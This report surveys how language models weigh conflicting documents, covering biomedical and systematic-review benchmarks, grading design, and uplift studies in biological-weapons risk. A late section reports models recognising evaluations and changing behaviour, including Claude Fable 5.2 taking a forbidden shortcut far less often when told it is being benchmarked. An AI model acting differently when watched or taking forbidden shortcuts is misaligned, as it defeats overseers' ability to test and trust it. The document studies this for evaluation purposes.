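### When to follow the document

The same calculation applies to a model's memory. If its memory of an obscure resin is right 60% of the time and the data sheet is right 95% of the time, the odds favour the data sheet by about 13 to 1, a 93% chance. On a basic fact, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, the model's memory might be right 99.9% of the time. If a document as reliable as the data sheet contradicted it, the odds would still favour the memory by more than 50 to 1. The model should follow the document when the subject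 is obscure or has changed since its training, and keep its own answer when the fact is well established and the document doesn't explain the difference.

Following a document also has a cost that depends on the model. Kawada and Kellis show that a source improves a model's accuracy only if the source is right more often than a threshold:

threshold = (*G* − *P*₋) / (*P*₊ − *P*₋)

Here *G* is the model's accuracy without the source, *P*₊ is its accuracy when the source is right, and *P*₋ is its accuracy when the source is wrong. The formula assumes that the model treats the source the same way regardless of how reliable it is, and that a correct source leads to better answers than a wrong one. The table applies the formula to two invented models reading documents that are right 75% of the time.

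| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (*G*) | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with a correct document (*P*₊) | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy with a wrong document (*P*₋) | 30% | 40% |
| Threshold | 62% | 86% |
| Accuracy with documents that are right 75% of the time | 79% | 84% |

The documents help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. The stronger model would do better to rely on them only where its own knowledge is poor, or to learn to reject the wrong ones.

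TRACK can't show whether a model weighs sources by their reliability. All the facts it supplies are correct, so a model that accepted every document would do well on it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could be easy to mislead, and they propose adding false material to later versions of TRACK.

A model's memory may also come from the documents it is reading. If it learned 150 °C from the trade summary during training and then finds the summary and its two copies in a search, its memory and the three documents share one origin. Counting them as four independent sources instead of one, each right 60% of the time, would lower the probability of 120 °C from 86% to 64%.

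## Drawing a conclusion when the evidence stays divided

Weighing the resin's sources gave 120 °C an 86% chance of being right if the three weaker sources copied one another, and a 73% chance if they were independent. Neither percentage settles what a model should write. It has four choices:

| Choice | When it fits | An answer about the resin |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to one conclusion | The documents agree, or the question names the condition that separates them | 120 °C, for a layer of the maker's thickness |
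| Commit with stated limits | The findings conflict, and one has clearly better support | Probably 120 °C, although a trade summary gives 150 °C without a source |
| Present both sides | The findings conflict, and their support is about equal | The maker measured 120 °C and a second laboratory 135 °C in the same test |
| Abstain | The documents don't establish an answer | The patent gives only a wide range |

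How sure a model should be before it commits depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the reader, a wrong one costs *c*, and an abstention is worth nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than nothing only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a ruined batch loses four times as much as a good one gains, the model should commit to a temperature only when that temperature is more than 80% likely to be correct. The probability for 120 °C is 86% if the weaker sources are copies and 73% if they are independent, so the model should commit to it only if they are copies. In practice, the threshold for giving only one temperature is higher than 80%, because the model can instead name both, which is more useful to the reader than no answer.

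### A test on 3,602 biomedical questions

Zhang and colleagues tested this step in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (November 2026). They looked for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some medical papers link positively and others negatively. An AI agent sorted the resulting questions into the team's four evidence states, described earlier, and proposed answers. Two reviewers checked 5,000 of the questions, and 3,602 passed both their review and a final automatic filter. The models saw only two to four abstracts per question, about 930 words in all, so a poor search could not cause a wrong answer.

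Eight models did three tasks, which the team scored separately:

1. Name the evidence state.
2. Answer in the way that state requires, for example by choosing one conclusion in a substantive conflict or abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. The abstracts must support the claims, and the answer must not contradict itself.
3. Reach the same main conclusion as the reviewers.

For the second and third tasks, each model answered once with only the question and abstracts, and once with the correct evidence state and a rule for handling it. In apparent conflicts, the question already named the deciding condition, such as the type of cell, so the model only had to find the matching study.

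One question is how ANP, a hormone the heart releases, is related to renin, a kidney enzyme that helps raise blood pressure. Some of the abstracts report that ANP stimulates renin in rats, and others that it inhibits renin. Nothing in them explains the difference, so the conflict is substantive. The reviewers chose inhibition. A model that replied "ANP can raise or lower renin, depending on the experiment" would fail the second and third tasks because it made no choice. If it chose stimulation, gave a sound reason and mentioned the opposing studies, it could pass the second task but would fail the third. To pass both, it would have to choose inhibition and report the stimulation findings as a limitation that doesn't cancel the conclusion.

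On average, the models labelled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent ones and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible evidence. They therefore tended to understate disagreement. The next table gives the share of answers that matched the reviewers' conclusion when the evidence state was available to the models.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient evidence |
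|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 93.0% | 33.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% | 99.8% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.1% | 93.0% | 13.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.7% | 82.1% | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6% | 80.8% | 10.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.9% | 91.6% | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.7% | 72.5% | 7.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.3% | 77.3% | 4.1% | 99.0% |

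Most models could integrate findings that fit together and abstain when the evidence was missing, but none matched the reviewers in more than about a third of substantive conflicts. Knowing the state and the rule raised average scores on these conflicts by 10 percentage points in the second task but by only 0.9 points in the third. The pressure to choose also led to more answers that gave reasons the abstracts didn't support, and more that withdrew their own conclusion when they came to the limitations.

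An automatic analysis examined the 5,376 answers that missed the reviewers' conclusion on substantive conflicts. It found that 69.16% did not commit to a main conclusion, 15.16% chose one that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen, and only 1.49% misread the evidence.

These averages combine weaker and stronger models, which miss in different ways. Qwen3.6-35B failed to commit in 89% of its misses, but Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in only 32%. In 42% of its misses, Gemini chose the other side of a real disagreement. If those choices counted as correct, its score on substantive conflicts would rise from 33.9% to about 62%. That figure is too generous, since some abstract supports almost any choice in a substantive conflict, but it shows how much the score depends on whether the reviewers were right.

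### How firm the reviewers' conclusions are

A formula ranked the candidate answers, and the reviewers then confirmed or rejected its output. Each source starts with a strength of 0.65 if it is original research or 0.62 if it is a review, plus up to 0.02 for the standing of its journal. A review in the most prestigious journal therefore starts at 0.64, below any original study. By contrast, medical rankings of evidence usually put a review that pools several good trials above a single trial.

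The formula also rewards numbers. Let *z* be the total strength of the sources that support an answer minus the total strength of those that oppose it. If the sources don't also support or attack one another, the answer's own strength is

0.5 ± 0.5 × *z*² / (1 + *z*²)

with a plus if *z* is positive and a minus if it is negative. With two original studies for an answer and one against, *z* is 0.65 and the answer scores 0.65. The answer of the lone opposing study scores 0.35. Yet the rule that the models received told them that the number of studies is not a sufficient reason to prefer a conclusion.

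The reviewers could correct for this. They gave more weight to randomized trials and direct measurements than to preliminary findings, and kept only conflicts in which they thought one side had clearly better support. At least one of their decisions is still open to dispute. They concluded that a variant of the gene MTHFR raises the risk of bowel cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in the abstracts it had been given. The benchmark scored this as a miss, but a reader who trusts pooled results over single studies would side with Gemini.

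Experts who read the same papers don't always agree either. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had specialists appraise studies of whether microbes cause cancer. On multiple-choice items, they all gave different answers in 7.7% of cases but directly contradicted one another in only 1.2%. On rating scales, they all differed in 19.8% of cases, most often when scoring the overall evidence that a microbe causes cancer. Experts may therefore agree on what each paper found but disagree on what the papers show together, which is what the third task measures.

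The test probably made the models look worse than they are, because its grading rules fail any abstention on a substantive conflict, even a scientifically defensible one, and because several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The choice of grader also affected the results. In a sample of 144 answers to substantive conflicts, 14.6% agreed with the reviewers according to one grading model and 23.6% according to another, though both figures are far below those for the other states.

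The refusals were still unjustified, because the rule told the models to pick one conclusion and state the opposing evidence as a limitation. The team also suspected that a ban on outside "quality rankings" had discouraged the models from comparing studies. When they clarified the ban for Qwen3.6-35B on 100 questions, agreement rose only from 6 to 9, a difference that could be due to chance.

Outside a benchmark, a reader may not need a model to decide which of two conflicting findings is right. Someone setting an oven, for example, is better off knowing that the maker found 120 °C and a second laboratory 135 °C than knowing only the better-supported figure. If extra heat does the part no harm, 135 °C works under both findings. If extra heat damages the part, the reader needs a test on a sample more than a model's guess.

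### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Systematic reviews offer a firmer standard because reviewers follow a published method. They collect all the studies that meet fixed criteria, judge their quality and, where possible, pool the results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for reviews of medical treatments. Its 284 questions ask whether an outcome, such as the rate of strokes, is higher, lower or the same under one treatment than under another. Each of 24 models received the studies behind the review's conclusion, as full text or abstracts, and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect.

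The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. On 53 questions, no model gave the right answer. DeepSeek V3 made opposite mistakes on two of these.

The first question was how daily testing of pupils who had been in contact with COVID-19 compared with ten days of isolation. There was only one trial, and Cochrane's reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It took the trial's statistically insignificant result as evidence that the two policies were equally good, and it used the figure for symptomatic infections although the question was about all infections.

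The second question was whether draining fluid after surgery prevents lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph. One study had mixed results and the other found no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the two studies and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 identified the conflict and answered "uncertain effect" without combining the numbers.

The first mistake was more common across all the models. They rarely answered "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference", although the former means that the studies can't show what the effect is and the latter that they found no real gap. Models also did much better when all the studies agreed. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when each study on its own supported the review's answer and 41.2% when none did. When none did, the right answer had to come from judging the studies or pooling them, because repeating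 their findings leads to the wrong one.

Prompting models to grade each study's design before answering helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and later tests have not shown that the problem is solved. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, June 2026) had systems find studies for 86 published meta-analyses and write up the result. With GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, the direction of the conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) matched the published one in 51% to 62% of cases. The systems also dropped much of the evidence. When GPT-5.4 received only the studies used in the published meta-analysis, its reports listed 48% of them on average. A model that leaves out half the studies may find the evidence one-sided when the full set is divided.

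*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared whole written conclusions with Cochrane reviews. GPT-5.1's conclusions contradicted the review at least once in 84.0% of cases, and in 80.6% when the model could not access the review. Under this strict measure, one wrong detail in a long answer counts as a contradiction, even though it may not change the main point.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, reversed the findings in every abstract they gave the models. Scores fell from 2.5–3.2 out of 5 to about 1, because the models wrote coherent conclusions from the false evidence. Ha and colleagues count this as a failure to reject misinformation, but the reversed abstracts all agreed with one another, so a model could have rejected them only by relying on its training instead.

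In the newest results, agents scored much higher when they could find an existing synthesis than when they had to produce their own. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open-weight agents 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agents could find the review, they averaged 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rarely got the direction of the effect wrong. On a subset of 40 questions, with the review hidden and the search limited to earlier papers, they averaged 0.32 to 0.57. Part of the drop came from the 43 of 160 runs in which agents ran out of steps before answering. Submitted answers averaged 0.56 to 0.64. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten were too cautious, expressing less certainty than the review, and two overclaimed.

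### Detecting an answer that is too definite

Tests like these need an expert conclusion for comparison, which most questions lack. ConflictScore, the measure by Liu and colleagues described earlier, needs only the answer and its documents. It consists of two scores. CS-C is the share of claims with evidence on both sides. CS-R is the proportion of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim, averaged over all claims.

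In one example, documents support and contradict four of an answer's six claims, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R is 0.38.

The scores can detect overconfidence because a document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim. Suppose someone asks whether everyone should be vaccinated, and two documents recommend it while two warn about exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. The claim that everyone should be vaccinated has two documents for it and two against, so its ratio is 0.5. The claim that most people should be vaccinated, with those exceptions, scores better, with a ratio of 0, because all four documents partly support it and none contradict it.

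Models do well at the first step, spotting claims with evidence on both sides. On 2,293 test claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of the conflicts, and 98.0% of the claims it flagged were conflicts. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test's labels.

Lowering the scores by asking for balance is harder. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each from conflicting web pages. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts lowered CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 mini, and raised it from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B. They think the way the measure splits claims may be responsible. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the program may separate these into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. The report can therefore score worse for presenting both sides,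 as the instructions asked.

To test whether the scores can improve answers, the team used the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model answered using ten Google results. ConflictScore then identified the claims with conflicting evidence, and the model answered again with that information. For comparison, the team also tried a prompt that only asked the model to consider the evidence carefully.

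| Model | Search results only | With a careful prompt | With ConflictScore feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The feedback helped every model, but it raised scores by only 0.8 to 2.2 points more than the careful prompt did. Most of the changes were for the better. Among the answers with detected conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 right answers to wrong ones.

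With only two options, a model that abandons a wrong answer always ends up with the right one, so the gains would probably be smaller on open questions. The test also can't show whether feedback makes written answers less overconfident, because the models only had to pick an option. One of the spoiled answers was about gum in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are illegal. The model switched from the right answer because four of the documents stated that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it can push a model toward a popular error. Having the model judge how trustworthy each document was raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by only 0.16 points.

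### Wording the conclusion

A model that weighs the evidence correctly can still mislead through its wording. Many medical reviews use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence on four levels, and Gumus scored whether the agents' wording matched the level. The last column gives the share of runs in which the wording didn't match, when the agents could find the review.

| Certainty of the evidence | Fitting wording | Runs with unfitting wording |
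|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement: the drug reduces pain | 10% |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces pain | 29% |
| Low | The drug may reduce pain | 48% |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | 5% |

Of the answers whose wording didn't fit the evidence, 78% were too strong. In 92% of the runs that lost this point, the agent named an acceptable level of certainty but described the effect in words that didn't match it. For example, an answer might rate the certainty of the evidence as low and still open with "the drug makes little or no difference", so a reader who stopped there would miss the doubt. Physicians had not yet reviewed Gumus's scoring rules, and they may decide that some of these plain statements are acceptable. A second grading model found nearly the same error rate.

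Prompts can reduce overconfidence. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an instruction to check whether the available evidence is sufficient before answering a clinical question. Across four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the instruction cut the share of dangerously overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. The size of the reduction depended on which model graded the answers, and the instruction made some of the tested models less helpful.

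For the conflict between the maker and the second laboratory, a good answer could be: "A layer of the maker's thickness needs 120 °C according to the maker, but 135 °C according to a second laboratory that repeated the test. Neither report explains the difference. If extra heat does no harm, 135 °C is enough according to both." This answer attributes each figure, doesn't invent a reason for the gap, and tells the reader when 135 °C is enough. ConflictScore might still mark the answer down if it split the first sentence into two claims, because each figure contradicts one of the documents.

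## Testing whether a model can do the job

Suppose the factory wants a model to answer questions from its whole library of data sheets, papers and patents. Published scores are weak evidence of whether the model can do this, because each score depends on the documents, search tools and grading rules used, so the factory needs its own test. The test's designers have to decide where the documents come from, whether the model must search for them, who sets the right answers, what counts as a pass and which people to compare the model with.

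### Real or invented documents

Real documents can disagree because, for example, many pages still repeat an outdated fact. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on this kind of material. Six researchers spent eight months writing questions that bring up conflicting or unhelpful pages in a Google search. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the right answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Every question needed a single answer backed by a web page, and had to pass at least two reviewers and then an expert.

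The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. It includes Seal-0, a core of 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout all got wrong in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score zero on Seal-0 by construction, and another model can score higher partly because it gets different questions wrong.

With invented documents, the test's designer knows the correct answer and the model can't have learned it in training. But such documents tend to be tidier than real ones, and a model may recognize them as artificial. The factory could compromise by copying real documents from its library and changing one detail, such as a layer's thickness. It would have to keep the altered copies out of the library.

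### A fixed pack or open search

A fixed pack of documents tests only reading and judgement. Open search tests the whole job, but the results change from day to day and a wrong answer can have several causes. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 Seal-Hard questions with three commercial search services. It answered 25, 25 and 26 correctly, but not the same ones each time, and got 44 right with at least one service.

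With the three services, evidence for the right answer came up for only 33, 24 and 19 of the 100 questions. In most of the failures, therefore, the model never saw the evidence it needed, so these failures show little about how it handles conflict. At least seven right answers with the third service had no visible support. They may have come from training, or from evidence that the model labelling the pages had missed.

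Even when Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only a page that contained or implied the answer, it missed more than half of the Seal-Hard questions. It got 48.0% right, against 20.5% with its own search.

A middle course is to let the model search a fixed collection, as in *CMASS* (2026), a suite of 423 questions for search agents. This suits the factory, whose library is already fixed. The test should also use the tools the model will have in real work, since these can matter as much as the model. In *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.0% of website tasks with a set-up that combined search and a browser, compared with an average of 54.7% with three browser-only programs.

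### Who sets the right answer

A test designer who alters the documents knows the answer, but with real documents somebody has to work it out and can get it wrong. One SealQA question asks how many offices Google has opened in the Asia-Pacific, Africa and Middle East regions since January 2022. The reference answer is 11, because Wikipedia listed 23 offices then and 34 when the team checked. That is the net change, so if any office had closed in between, Google would have opened more than 11, and the grader would mark a correct count wrong.

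Reference answers also go out of date. About a quarter of SealQA's questions have answers that typically change within a year, so Pham and colleagues have committed to reviewing them regularly.

For the factory, two engineers could separately answer each question from the same documents before either sees a model's reply. If they still disagree after discussing a question, the right answer is probably to report both figures, and the test should accept that.

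### What counts as a pass

The choice of pass mark can change how large the difference between two methods looks. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compares two ways for a model to search a program's code. The pass rate was 65.2% for one and 46.2% for the other, and the remaining answers were rated partial or failed. A different pass mark would move answers between these classes, so the researchers treated a comparison of the raw scores as their main evidence.

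Grading rules also determine whether a model benefits from admitting doubt. SealQA's grader accepts a right answer even if the model adds that it isn't sure. It labels "I don't know" separately but doesn't count it towards accuracy. *CMASS* counts unanswered questions as failures. Under either rule, a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention, so a model that always guesses has an advantage.

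That is the wrong incentive for setting an oven. Before seeing any results, the factory should set a separate limit on wrong answers stated as fact.

### Which people to compare with

Pham and colleagues asked five graduate-level language researchers to answer 50 Seal-Hard questions, with up to 15 minutes for each. They then gave these volunteers five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information.

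| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 28.0% |
| Average person, own searches | 38.8% |
| Best person, own searches | 64.0% |
| Average person, five pages supplied | 50.4% |
| Best person, five pages supplied | 72.0% |

The model scored 11 points below the average person and 36 below the best one, so how bad it looks depends on the baseline. The volunteers were not specialists in sports, chemistry or most of the other subjects. They had also tried each question once before receiving the pages, which may explain part of the improvement.

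The factory's natural baseline is the engineer who answers such questions now, with the same documents and the usual amount of time. If an engineer will review the model's answers, the test should also measure how well the two do together. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, specialists did far better when they worked with checking agents than when they worked alone.

### SealQA since its launch

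Scores on SealQA have risen a good deal since 2025, but not steadily. The table combines figures from Pham and colleagues, from Selvam and Ghosh, and from two websites that collect results, Wizwand's *Complex Reasoning on Seal-0* and LLM Stats' *Seal-0*. All the models could search.

| When | Model | Seal-0 | Seal-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| At launch, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8% | 11.0% |
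| At launch, 2025 | o3 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| After launch | GPT-5 | 43.2% | 63.8% |
| Wizwand, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 51.4% | Not listed |
| Wizwand, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4% | Not listed |
| LLM Stats, May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 57.4% | Not listed |
| Selvam and Ghosh, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 25–26% of 100 questions |

DeepSeek-R1 did better on Seal-Hard without search (22.4%) than with it, so the noisy pages hurt its performance more than they helped. GPT-5 improved from 37.8% to 63.8% with search.

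GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be less than half as capable as GPT-5. Selvam and Ghosh limited GPT-5.4 to ten rounds and used outside search services, while GPT-5 had ChatGPT's built-in search. They also graded answers differently, and some reference answers may have changed by the time they ran their test. Scores depend on the tools and grader as well as the model, and even GPT-5 has two Seal-0 scores eight points apart.

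The two websites' figures stop in spring 2026, so they leave out later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may do much better. Scores on a public test can also rise for reasons other than skill, such as a model finding the dataset online. Pham and colleagues warn that they can't prevent this when a model has web access, and their conference slides name Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi among the dataset's users. The factory should therefore keep its own test questions private.

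### The same task with and without the trouble

If a model scores 60% on a set of conflicting documents, the conflicts may have caused the errors, or the questions may just be hard. A paired design separates these explanations by giving the model each task twice, once with the conflict and once without. *DRNoise* and the MisKnow-Agent experiments both used this design, which made it possible to attribute the failures to the false document.

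The clean and troubled packs should otherwise be identical. If the troubled pack has an extra document, the clean pack needs a harmless one of similar length. Models don't always give the same answer, so it also helps to run the clean pack twice and count the changes between runs to see how much variation is due to chance.

Each reply then needs three scores, much as Zhang and colleagues used for their biomedical questions:

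- **Detection:** did the model report the conflict, gap or false document, and did it report any in the clean version?
- **Choice:** did it pick the claim that the evidence best supports?
- **Uncertainty:** did it sound as sure as the evidence allows, and abstain when the documents didn't settle the question?

A model can fail any one of these and pass the others. For example, it might choose 120 °C for the resin without mentioning that three documents give 150 °C, or it might point out that the 150 °C figure has no source and use it anyway.

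### A worked test of 100 tasks

Suppose the factory writes 100 questions about its library. In the clean version of the test, the documents agree and contain the answer. In the troubled version, 80 questions involve a conflicting or false document, but a careful reader can still find the answer. For the other 20, the designer has removed the deciding detail from the documents, so the model should abstain. Two hypothetical models take the test.

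| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, clean version (of 100) | 94 | 90 |
| False alarms, clean version (of 100) | 2 | 9 |
| Trouble reported, troubled version (of 100) | 35 | 78 |
| Right answers where one exists (of 80) | 72 | 56 |
| Needless abstentions (of 80) | 0 | 18 |
| Correct abstentions (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers stated as fact (of 100) | 28 | 10 |
| **Average on the troubled version** | **72%** | **72%** |

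The averages are identical, but Model A always answers. It gave 28 wrong answers, 20 of them to questions that the documents couldn't answer, while Model B gave ten. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the net value to the factory is 72 − 4 × 28 = −40 for Model A and 56 − 4 × 10 = 16 for Model B. Model A is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, or if the library almost always contains the answer.

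The results also have a margin of error, because another 100 questions would have given slightly different scores. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 tasks. Scores on part of a test are less certain because they are based on fewer tasks. Model B's 16 correct abstentions out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and Model A's zero out of 20 with a rate of up to about 17%. Those ranges don't overlap, so even 20 tasks are enough to show that the models differ in how often they correctly abstain.

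Smaller differences in score don't show which condition is better. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, or 13, 19 and 16 of 111 questions. Pham and colleagues reasonably concluded that more reasoning brings no reliable gain, but these scores can't show that it does harm. The uncertainty remains even when both conditions use the same questions. When Selvam and Ghosh compared two search services on the same 100 questions, each led to 25 correct answers, but the true difference could be nine questions in either direction.

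### Model judges

Grading thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so most teams use a model as the judge. A judge may favour answers written in its own style, including those from models by the same developer. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If the judge accepts every right answer but also 20% of one model's wrong answers and 5% of the other's, their scores will be 68% and 62%.

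SealQA's judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and many of the models it graded were also OpenAI's. The judge agreed with two human graders on 98 of 100 answers. This suggests it is generally accurate, though its true error rate could be as high as 7%, and a single figure for all models can't show whether the errors favoured one developer. Selvam and Ghosh were more careful about this, using Kimi K2.6, from another developer, to label the evidence that GPT-5.4 had seen. One of them checked 180 labels without knowing which search service each came from, and agreed with Kimi on 164 of the 174 clear cases.

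An engineer at the factory could likewise regrade a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge grades one model more leniently than the engineer does, the scores need correcting.

### Answers known from training

A model that already knows the answers can pass a test without reconciling any sources. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a research search tool, includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged 208 scientific claims. The model was right on 87.6% of them without documents, which left only about 26 claims where documents could help. With the tool, it was right on 94.4%.

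The simplest way to check whether the model is answering from memory is a third run in which it gets the question but no documents, as in *CMASS*. The factory can then report separately on the tasks that the model couldn't answer from memory. Removing the other tasks would be a mistake, since real work includes documents that contradict something the model knows.

### Tests that a model recognizes

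Some models now notice that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The rate is probably lower for ordinary technical questions, such as one about resin, because they look much less like alignment evaluations.

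A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The share is probably lower for ordinary technical questions, such as one about resin, because they look much less like tests of behaviour than the audit does.

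*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which one added line told models that their task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The evidence is thin because the experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap. If the same thing happens with documents, a model might check sources more carefully in the factory's test than in its daily work.

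The factory can run its own tasks with and without such a line. A large difference in results would be a warning, but finding no difference would prove little, because the model may have suspected a test both times. Unrealistic documents make that suspicion more likely. To check for them, the factory can mix altered copies with untouched ones and ask the model, in a separate session, which were altered. If the model can tell, the copies need more work.

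A model is less likely to recognize a test if the questions are ones that engineers asked last year and that oven trials have since answered. Once the model is in use, an engineer can also check a random sample of its answers. A sample of 100 has the same margin of error, about 10 points, but it comes from actual work.

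## What the ability adds to risk in dangerous fields

The factory wants a model that sorts out conflicting documents as well as possible, but in fields related to biological and chemical weapons the same ability is also a reason for concern. The open literature there is scattered, inconsistent and incomplete. Anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to work out which findings apply, which are wrong and what has been left out, and that has taken expertise. A model that does this well could help people who lack that expertise.

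The argument that this ability adds to risk holds only if sorting out the literature is a real obstacle, if a model can do it for someone who can't check the result, and if the answer then gets that person further in practice.

### Materials, equipment and skill

The usual reply is that information is seldom the main obstacle, because a person also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. How strong this reply is depends on whether the people who lack the information also lack the skill.

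Suppose 1,000 people try to make the resin from published papers. Only 100 can make sense of the papers, and half of those have the skill to do the work, so 50 succeed. A model then helps another 300 understand the papers. If half of them have the skill, the number of successes rises from 50 to 200. But people who couldn't follow the papers have probably had little laboratory practice. If only 5% of them have the skill, the number rises to 65. Scarce materials would lower all these totals without changing the ratios, provided they were equally scarce for everyone.

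Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They identify elements of success that a model can describe in words, drawing on the case of a past attacker who carried out complex chemical work and on earlier efforts to write down difficult laboratory work step by step. They then questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding laboratory project and judged the guidance accurate.

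Their argument is most convincing where "tacit" knowledge is simply unwritten. The resin paper might leave out the layer's thickness, which anyone could have written down and a model might find in another document. Knowing by eye when the surface is ready is harder to put into words. If most of what experts call tacit knowledge is like the layer's thickness, a model that fills gaps well removes much of the barrier.

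The evidence on how much this ability adds to risk is limited. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models can't show whether a novice could carry out the advice. They had no comparison group using only books and the internet, so they also couldn't measure how much the models added. One attacker's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

### Novices on digital tasks

Uplift studies compare people who are given a model with people who have only ordinary sources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) of Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but not use AI tools. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest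 tasks.

Novices were roughly 3.4 times as accurate with models as without them, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate uses a ratio of odds. Ten people without a science background answered the short question sets, each alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants, who could program, mostly did one long task each.

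Average scores, from 0 to 1:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
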